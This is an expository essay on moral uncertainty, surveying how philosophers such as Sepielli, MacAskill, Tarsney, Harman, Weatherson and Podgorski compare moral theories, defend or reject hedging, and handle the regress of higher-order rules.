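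Sepielli concludes that the original descriptions of the two views were incomplete. The harmless view and the cruelty view each have many versions, which differ in how their gaps compare with those on other views. The student divides her credence between two versions on which human cruelty is equally bad. Each version includes the comparison between their gaps, just as utilitarianism includes the claim that producing more well-being is better. Sepielli suggests that we overlook such comparisons because they make no difference to someone who is certain of a theory.

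This seems right about the student, and it explains why the 2009 method looked natural in her case. It less clearly explains the comparison. If someone asks what makes cruelty to humans equally bad on the two versions, the answer is that they are the versions on which it is equally bad. That may be enough for the student, who already knows which versions she is considering, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure between textbook utilitarianism and textbook Kantianism, with no particular versions in mind. Sepielli accepts that comparisons often seem impossible, or too rough to be useful in ordinary moral dilemmas.

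MacAskill had already defended a similar idea, which he called amplified theories. One theory is an amplified version of another if all its gaps are larger by the same factor. His example is Sophie, who thinks her friends' and family's welfare matters more than strangers', and then comes to believe that everyone's matters equally. Suppose she used to give her friends and family a weight of 3 and strangers a weight of 1. She could now give everyone a weight of 1, because she no longer thinks personal relationships add any value ("Benthamite utilitarianism"). Or she could give everyone a weight of 3, because she has come to see all of humanity as her kin ("kinship utilitarianism").

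The Benthamite and kinship versions of utilitarianism rank all actions identically, and the differences in value between actions are in the same proportions on both, but MacAskill argues that they are different theories. They explain differently why it is good to save a life. It would be fitting for Sophie to feel disappointed if the Benthamite version were true, and to feel a new connection with strangers if the kinship version were. If she also has some credence in a rival to utilitarianism, she should follow utilitarianism more often if her version is the kinship one, because more is at stake on it.

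To explain how this is possible, MacAskill appeals to a debate about physical quantities. On one view, facts about mass are fundamentally facts about which objects are heavier than which, so it makes no sense to suppose that everything could have been twice as massive. On the other view, which MacAskill favours, each object has a certain amount of mass in itself, and everything could have been twice as massive. If actions likewise have definite amounts of value in themselves, these amounts form a universal scale for comparing how large the differences in value between actions are according to any two theories.

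The analogy gives a straightforward answer to what makes comparisons true, but it requires a fairly substantial metaphysics of value. MacAskill doesn't think anyone should be certain of it, so he advises the agent to reserve some credence for the possibility that theories can't be compared, and to use equal variance in that case. To tell which comparisons are true, he treats the versions of a theory as separate hypotheses that can be more or less plausible. If Sophie was drawn to utilitarianism by its simplicity, she should probably accept the Benthamite version. If she was drawn to it because it seemed arbitrary which people she has special relationships with, the kinship version makes more sense. This works well for someone revising an earlier view, but someone who learns two complete theories from a textbook has no earlier view to hold fixed.

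### Shared values

Ross suggested in 2006 that we look for pairs of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and use that difference as a common unit. Sepielli now considers this better than his own method, because Ross appeals to the values underlying a ranking, such as the badness of pain, and not just the ranking itself. But two theories could rank options the same way and explain those rankings the same way, yet still differ in scale.

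Tarsney develops the idea for a limited range of cases. Clara is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is valuable, but she is unsure whether beauty is valuable too. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. Tarsney measures pleasure in "hedons" and defines an "aestheton" as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. The expected value of an option O is then:

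EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

If p is 0.6, an option with 7 hedons and 8 aesthetons has an expected value of 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.2, so it narrowly beats one with 10 hedons and no aesthetons. The comparison works because Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, which Tarsney stipulates is the same on both theories. He admits that this won't always hold. Someone might accept the pleasure-only theory assuming that there are objective moral facts, and the broader theory assuming that value depends on our attitudes. A hedon might then not be worth the same on both.

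The approach offers a partial answer to Hudson. Tarsney argues that a theory on which only pleasure matters can be compared with one on which only knowledge matters if the agent also has some credence in theories on which both matter. Those theories provide an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge, as long as the rate is the same in all of them.

Sometimes shared values give only a rough comparison. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that counts the interests of people below some threshold of well-being twice as much as those of people above it. This second theory could give more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does, or less to the well off. Tarsney thinks the answer depends on the reasons behind the theory. The badly off count for more than they do on utilitarianism if deprivation is a further evil on top of the suffering it causes, while the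 well off count for less if they have a weaker claim on others' help. Where there is no such explanation, the badly off should still count for between one and two times what they do on utilitarianism.

That range is enough to settle some choices. Suppose Simone finds the theories equally likely and can give 10 units of well-being to someone below the threshold or 12 to someone above it. She should help the person below the threshold whatever the true weight is within the range. If the person above the threshold would get 14 units, what she should do depends on the exact weight.

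The shared content needn't be a value. Tarsney also describes David, who accepts absolute moral prohibitions and thinks one applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that an act would violate it. David wonders whether to kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people. Suppose David is 70% confident that Thomas is an innocent threat and, independently, 60% confident that killing innocent threats is forbidden. His confidence that killing Thomas would violate a prohibition is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which is below his threshold, so he may kill Thomas. David has taken account of his moral uncertainty without calculating an expected value.

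Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a comparability class, and concedes that such classes may turn out to be "few, small, and far between". But he thinks even a few of them defeat the argument that hedging is always impossible. Investors can reasonably calculate expected returns even though some values, such as patriotism and family, may be incomparable. Similarly, an agent could hedge among versions of consequentialism, hedge separately among versions of deontology, and choose between the two groups some other way, perhaps by a best guess. This is probably the most secure result in the debate, but it doesn't cover the comparison many people most want to make, between consequentialism and its rivals.

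### Working backwards, and doing without theories

Ross also suggested working backwards from judgements about what to do. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in a theory that favours one option and 0.9 in a theory that favours another, and it is appropriate for her to follow the less likely theory. Then the difference in value between the options must be at least nine times as large on that theory as on the other. Riedener defends a similar, constructivist view, on which comparisons between theories hold because of how we should choose under uncertainty. His theorem shows how a suitably coherent set of such judgements determines the theories' relative weights.

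MacAskill objects that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Kate has credence 0.8 in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 0.2 in Singer's view that she must give much of it away. It seems appropriate for her to give, but only because we already think that much more is at stake if Singer is right. A constructivist can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that judgements about what to do are at least more familiar than a universal scale of value.

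Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that the agent should stop thinking about theories. In the formula that *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* attributes to Carr, the agent multiplies each amount of value that an act might have by her credence that it is the true amount, then adds up the results. All these credences concern a single quantity, the act's true value, so there are no theories to compare.

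In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that the agent still has to justify putting all her numbers on one scale. He imagines Extani, who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between W. D. Ross's views and Peter Singer's. Extani then finds a blog post in which Singer recommends one value function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He can now work with these instead of the theories, but he has no reason to think that the two functions use the same unit.

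Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and, using the same unit, gives eating the fish −6 and avoiding it −1. She finds the two assumptions equally likely, so eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, and she decides not to eat the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself using one unit, and it would be just as justified if she thought of them as theories.

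If Aboodi is right, Sepielli couldn't have solved the comparison problem in 2009 just by replacing whole theories with practical comparatives either. The agent in the meat case can compare the stakes because she holds the badness of human cruelty fixed while she changes her mind about animals. Extani got his two views from different philosophers, so he has nothing like that to hold fixed.

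## Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

Some critics think that people shouldn't hedge against moral uncertainty at all, even if the comparison problem can be solved. They accept that a doctor should take account of her uncertainty about drugs, but deny that the shopper's moral uncertainty about pigs similarly affects what she ought to do. Elizabeth Harman, one of these critics, named the view they oppose "moral uncertaintism". Sepielli adopted the name, though he had thought the view too obvious to need a name.

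### Hedging and bad motives

Brian Weatherson's "Running Risks Morally" (2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake and thinks the powder she is about to add is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha is choosing her dinner and thinks eating meat is probably fine but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson agrees that Carla does wrong if she adds the powder, even if it turns out to be sweetener. But he thinks Martha does nothing wrong by eating a steak unless eating meat really is wrong. His argument, which Sepielli (2016) examines in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, is roughly this:

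1. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if eating meat is permissible, she doesn't have to.
2. So if she gives up the steak because eating it might be wrong, her motive must be a concern for doing right as such, whatever that turns out to involve.
3. This is a bad motive. Good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and not just about doing whatever is right.
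4. So it isn't true that Martha ought to give up the steak because eating it might be wrong.

Premise 3 comes from Michael Smith, who called such motivation a fetish. Weatherson adds a case about self-interest. Bob is fairly sure that stopping at an art gallery would do him no good, but he gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this small credence gives Bob no reason to stop, and he thinks the same about Martha. Brian Hedden makes a shorter version of the argument.

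Sepielli rejects premise 2. Martha can act for the cow's sake without being sure that the cow matters, just as someone can drive to a grocery store that may be closed. Smith himself later wrote that the force of a moral judgement depends on how important the matter seems and how confident the person is. If someone asked Martha why she refused the steak, she would probably say that eating it might be very wrong, which sounds like a concern with wrongness. Sepielli explains that just mentioning the cow would suggest she was certain it mattered. In many cases, people have no doubt about what matters. A medical review board may be sure that patients' autonomy and well-being both count, and unsure only how to weigh them.

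Sepielli also rejects premise 3. Smith criticized people whose only ultimate concern is doing right, but Martha could care directly about people and animals when she knows what matters, and fall back on a concern for rightness when she doesn't. It is also unclear what better motive she could have. If she refuses to use any rule for moral uncertainty, she has to make what Sepielli calls a "leap of faith", which looks reckless from her own point of view.

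Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A man who would pull a child out of a pond only for the reward money still ought to pull her out. Sepielli makes the point with Kant's distinction between the moral worth of an action and its conformity with duty. This seems to be his best reply, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what moves people. Weatherson could reply that the bad motive is only evidence against the rule, but he would then have to say what makes the rule false.

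Sepielli agrees with Weatherson that one can't conclude that Martha should avoid steak just because eating it might be wrong and eating vegetables is certainly permissible. She also needs to know how wrong eating steak might be and what reasons she has to eat it. The 2009 rule requires exactly this information.

Sepielli thinks the most powerful intuition in his favor concerns moral inquiry. Nobody has yet established the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid, so in a sense everyone studying it ought to do more research, including those who happen to be right. He thinks the same is true of hard moral questions, such as whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Weatherson replies that moral inquiry is an attempt to put our values in order and doesn't require a concern for rightness as such. That may explain why inquiry is good, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty itself should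 be a reason for it. If Sepielli is right, moral uncertainty bears on at least one practical decision, whether to keep thinking, even if it would be a mistake to hedge against that uncertainty when choosing what to eat.

### Confidence in a monstrous morality

Harman's objection in 2015 was about blame:

1. A person isn't to blame for doing what she subjectively ought to do.
2. According to moral uncertaintism, what she subjectively ought to do depends on her moral credences.
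3. So if moral uncertaintism is true, someone who is confident enough in a monstrous morality can act on it and escape blame.
4. But confidence in a false morality is no excuse.
5. So moral uncertaintism is false.

Harman's example is a father who comes to suspect that driving is incompatible with women's proper role in society, and refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If his credences settle what he ought to do, then in one sense he acts rightly. On Harman's alternative, "actualism", what he subjectively ought to do depends on his beliefs about ordinary facts and on whichever moral view is actually true.

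Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives up the dependence on credences. He points out that someone who believes it is raining guides herself by a rule about the weather, "if it's raining, take an umbrella", and not by a rule about herself, "if I believe it's raining, take an umbrella". Likewise, someone who is unsure uses rules like "if there's a good chance of rain, take an umbrella". The chances in such rules are epistemic probabilities, which people express rather than report. An epistemic probability can differ from a person's credence, just as it can fail to rain when someone believes it is raining.

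The revised rule keeps the formula for expected objective value, but p(C) now stands for the epistemic probability of a comparative instead of the agent's credence in it. Suppose the father has credence 0.9 that refusing the lessons is better by 5 units, and 0.1 that it is worse by 5. Under the 2009 rule, the expected value of refusing is higher by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 units. Sepielli puts the epistemic probability of the father's view at about zero, so under the revised rule the expected value of refusing is lower by about 5 units, and the father ought to teach his daughter.

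This answers Harman, but the revision gives the father himself the same guidance as before. If he applies the revised rule, he will say there is a 90% chance that women shouldn't drive, and he'll get 4 again. Sepielli can say that the father is wrong about the probability, and he admits that in doing so he is expressing his own credences. So the revision changes how other people should judge the father's decision.

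The account of blame needs a further adjustment. Someone might accept a complicated theory that gives weight to pleasure, pain and autonomy but contains a subtle inconsistency. Once somebody has found the flaw, the theory's epistemic probability is zero, but having accepted it may still excuse the person. Sepielli suggests that blame depends partly on how probable it is that the things a person values really are valuable. This person wasn't clever enough to see the inconsistency, whereas the father's mistake shows a fault of character.

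### Whether basic moral claims can be merely probable

The revised rule brings back the worry that a basic moral claim can only have a probability of 1 or 0. Using credences avoids this worry, but epistemic probabilities aren't supposed to depend on what anyone thinks, and the basic truths of morality may be knowable a priori, that is, by reflection alone. If the worry is justified, the rule just requires people to do what is right given their beliefs about the facts, which is roughly Harman's view.

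In the 2018 chapter, Sepielli explains why this is hard to avoid. A claim has a probability between 0 and 1 only relative to a set of facts that leaves some out. Relative to all the facts, a coin that is going to land heads has a probability of 1 of landing heads. We get one half by leaving out future events and details too small to see. But basic moral truths are neither, so it isn't obvious which facts to leave out.

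Sepielli's examples suggest that moral claims do have such probabilities. If intending a harm is no worse than merely foreseeing it, then it is more likely to be permissible to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, because there is one less reason to think the push wrong. It still isn't certain, since the push might be wrong for some other reason. Sepielli thinks a full answer would have to explain how people acquire moral knowledge and why some of it is harder to acquire, which he doesn't attempt in the chapter.

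Arithmetic gives some support to the view that uncertainty about a moral theory can be rational. Someone who hasn't done the division can sensibly think it fairly likely that 7,919 is prime, even though calculation alone would settle the question, and ethics doesn't even have an agreed method of calculation. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski considers the opposing view, which Hedden seems to favour, that such uncertainty is never rational. Podgorski finds this very implausible, since people's moral intuitions conflict and we don't normally call someone irrational just for being unsure about ethics. Michael Titelbaum's argument, the best known for a similar conclusion, concerns false beliefs about rationality and doesn't show that uncertainty about morality is irrational.

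### Orders of subjective rightness

Harman also argues that believing a consideration is a reason for action doesn't make it one, and draws an analogy with reasoning. Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one, and it would lead her to conclude P, which her evidence doesn't support. Harman says that Mary shouldn't believe P, even when we take into account all her beliefs, including the one about reasoning.

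Sepielli answers by dividing subjective rightness into orders. First-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of ordinary facts and on the true moral theory, while second-order rightness depends on the probabilities of moral theories. If animals don't in fact matter, eating the steak may be first-order right for Martha while refusing it is second-order right. He denies there is any further fact about what she subjectively ought to do overall. Similarly, Mary's believing P is irrational given her evidence, but rational given what she thinks her evidence supports.

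So the 2009 rule gives only a second-order answer, alongside a view very like Harman's actualism. Harman can accept that one sense of "ought" depends on moral beliefs alone, but she thinks that sense is uninteresting. She compares it to asking how old Nora should believe the earth is if Nora considers only Tom's claim that it is 6,000 years old and ignores the scientists.

Sepielli agrees that Nora's "ought" is useless, but he thinks the "ought" for moral uncertainty is useful because it identifies a person's best attempt to do what she has reason to do. Martha can't set out to do what the true morality requires, since she doesn't know what that is, though she may do it by luck. He suspects that even his critics weigh the chances when they are in serious moral doubt. Harman's view gives people in that position no guidance, which is probably the main reason to prefer Sepielli's.

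### Uncertainty about the rule itself

The appeal to guidance leads to a regress. Someone who doubts that she should maximize expected value needs guidance about that too, and she may doubt any rule she finds for resolving that doubt. Sepielli (2014) takes up this regress in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*. In an AI-generated abstract of the paper, a judge named Solomon thinks that retribution probably justifies jailing Norman, a murderer, but isn't sure. Someone who has written a book on moral uncertainty advises him to free Norman, and Solomon jails him anyway.

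Suppose Solomon has credence 0.8 that jailing Norman is better by 1 unit and 0.2 that freeing him is better by 10. Freeing him then has the higher expected value, by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 units. But suppose Solomon also has credence 0.7 that people should follow the most probable moral view and 0.3 that they should maximize expected value. If he follows the more probable of these two rules, he'll jail Norman.

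It isn't clear what the book's author should tell him now. In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, another 2014 article, Sepielli uses an adviser called Tim to describe the difficulty. If Tim repeats his original rule, he is as unhelpful as someone who tells a morally uncertain person to do what's right. If he offers a higher rule for choosing between rules, it may contradict his earlier advice.

Sepielli's solution is to add higher levels of rules. Freeing Norman can be right at one level and jailing him right at the next, with no overall verdict. Following Elizabeth Anderson, he holds that we should combine two kinds of value only if we have a practical need to, and he thinks Solomon has no such need because, from Solomon's point of view, the levels can't conflict. If Solomon is certain of a rule at one level, he can act on it without looking higher. If he is uncertain, he can't guide himself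 by any rule at that level and has to look to the next. Only an onlooker would see that the correct rules at the two levels disagree.

Critics who accept rules for factual uncertainty aren't clearly better off. People who agree about the asteroid may still be unsure whether to maximize expected value or be more cautious, and they would need a further rule to decide. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants rules to guide people, but it has less force against Weatherson, who has since argued that answers to normative questions don't have to guide anyone. Someone who wants a rule only for assigning blame can stop adding rules at the point where blame no longer depends on what people believe.

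In practice, the levels may converge on one act. Suppose Sepielli slightly favours a theory on which A is better than B, but more is at stake on a rival theory on which B is better. At the next level, he is 90% confident that he should hedge, which favours B, and 10% confident that he should follow the more probable theory, which favours A. One level higher, following the more probable rule favours B. Hedging between the rules also favours B if their stakes are equal. For example, if each rule assigns 10 to the act it favours and −10 to the other, B gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and A gets −8. So he can be sure that he should do B without being sure of any rule. But this calculation compares the stakes on two rules, which brings back the comparison problem one level up.

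Even when the higher levels don't pick out a single act, they may rule some out. A person might never learn whether A or B is better and still find that both are better than C, D and E. Trammell (2021) looks for another solution to the regress in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*. A fixed point would be an assessment of the options that further levels of uncertainty leave unchanged. For instance, if the competing rules at one level score an act at 0 and 10, those at the next at 3 and 7, and those after that at 4.6 and 5.4, the scores may be converging on 5.

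Sepielli notes that people rarely feel stuck in a regress, because they need a rule only for doubts they are conscious of, and conscious doubt runs out. But losing the doubt doesn't remove the risk of acting wrongly. A doctor who is unsure whether a child can safely take a medicine might drink some coffee, feel confident, and prescribe it. This should not reassure the child's parents any more than if she had prescribed it while still in doubt.

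So there will be leaps of faith, but Sepielli thinks a later leap is better than an earlier one. A leap isn't completely random, because the person acts on some rule they have taken for granted. The doctor wouldn't give the child turpentine, for example. Once someone has considered several plausible rules, it would be odd for them to act on one and give the others no weight, as though those had no chance of being right. The argument is appealing, but it assumes that rules one merely suspects are correct deserve some weight, and Weatherson and Harman deny this about morality.

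Some philosophers conclude from the regress that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe. That would be a real concession to the critics, but the norm wouldn't have to be a moral one. It might only require people to do what they believe they ought to do, which would still leave room for moral uncertainty to affect what they should do.

### An angel, a devil and a further question

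Podgorski (2019) presents the most direct recent challenge to the critics. In Podgorski's example, Heloise thinks two theories of value are equally likely. On theory A, releasing a creature called an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, these values are reversed. An honest angel who knows what is good brings her a box with one of the creatures inside and tells her that opening it will be good. She obviously ought to open it. If an equally honest and knowledgeable devil brings her a box and says that opening it will be bad, she obviously ought not to open it.

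Suppose theory A is true. If only Heloise's uncertainty about the facts matters, the expected value of opening the angel's box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave it closed. Opening the devil's box has the same expected value, because she thinks an azzip and a buzzip are equally likely in both cases. A norm that ignores her moral uncertainty must rank the boxes equally, whatever attitude to risk we build into it.

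Many rules for moral uncertainty fail too, since they use the same 50% chances to calculate expected value on each theory. Podgorski proposes using the probability of each creature given that the theory is true. If theory A is true, the angel's box certainly contains an azzip, and if theory B is true, it certainly contains a buzzip, so opening it is worth 1 either way. Podgorski notes that Sepielli's 2009 rule already gets this right. This seems to be because the rule assigns probabilities to comparatives, and Heloise is certain that opening the angel's box is better than leaving it closed. This advantage of the 2009 paper's approach doesn't depend on its failed method of comparison.

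The critics could reply, in Weatherson's spirit, that Heloise should care about what happens to the creatures and their victims, not about goodness as such. Podgorski answers that we can tell the same story about fairness, respect or well-being, and few people would call it fetishistic to care about those. The critics could also assess her options using the probabilities given the true theory, whichever it is. But suppose Huck wrongly believes that property rights are inviolable, while his friend Tom is a hedonist and happens to be right. Tom wants to steal a book that they believe contains all the moral truths, and he will go on a rampage if it disagrees with him. On this proposal Huck should help, because if hedonism is true, the book will almost certainly agree with Tom. Yet Huck fully expects the theft to be wrong and the rampage to follow.

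Podgorski's argument makes it hard to believe that moral uncertainty never matters. It doesn't show that people should maximize expected value, because a suitably adjusted version of My Favourite Theory also gives the right answers about the boxes.

The question has spread to law. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) asks what a judge should do when she knows the relevant facts, laws and theories of adjudication but doubts which theory is correct. She must rule whether or not philosophers have settled the dispute.

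In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg (2023) doubts that any claim about what an agent ought to do could settle her decision. Sepielli's approach produces several "oughts", and Risberg argues that the agent can always wonder which one to act on. Telling her that she objectively ought to follow the objective "ought" doesn't help, because she also subjectively ought to follow the subjective one. Risberg therefore finds Sepielli's 2014 solution unconvincing. Sepielli could reply that once an adviser tells a doctor which drug is objectively best, the doctor is no longer uncertain, so the "oughts" no longer diverge and she will prescribe that drug.

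But Risberg gives another case, which involves no uncertainty. Suppose lying is always wrong, and someone who knows this could prevent great suffering by telling a lie. She knows that, all things considered, she ought to tell the truth, yet she might still hesitate or decide to lie. Risberg concludes that the question of what to do isn't about any fact, even a moral one, and that people answer it by forming an intention.

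If this is right, Solomon could be certain that it is rational to free Norman and still have to decide whether to do it. The expected value rule could still be true, but the argument from guidance would need restating. Sepielli objects that actualism leaves a morally uncertain person without an answer about what to do, but on Risberg's view Sepielli's own rule does too. Sepielli could still say that his rule, unlike actualism, gives her something to base her decision on.
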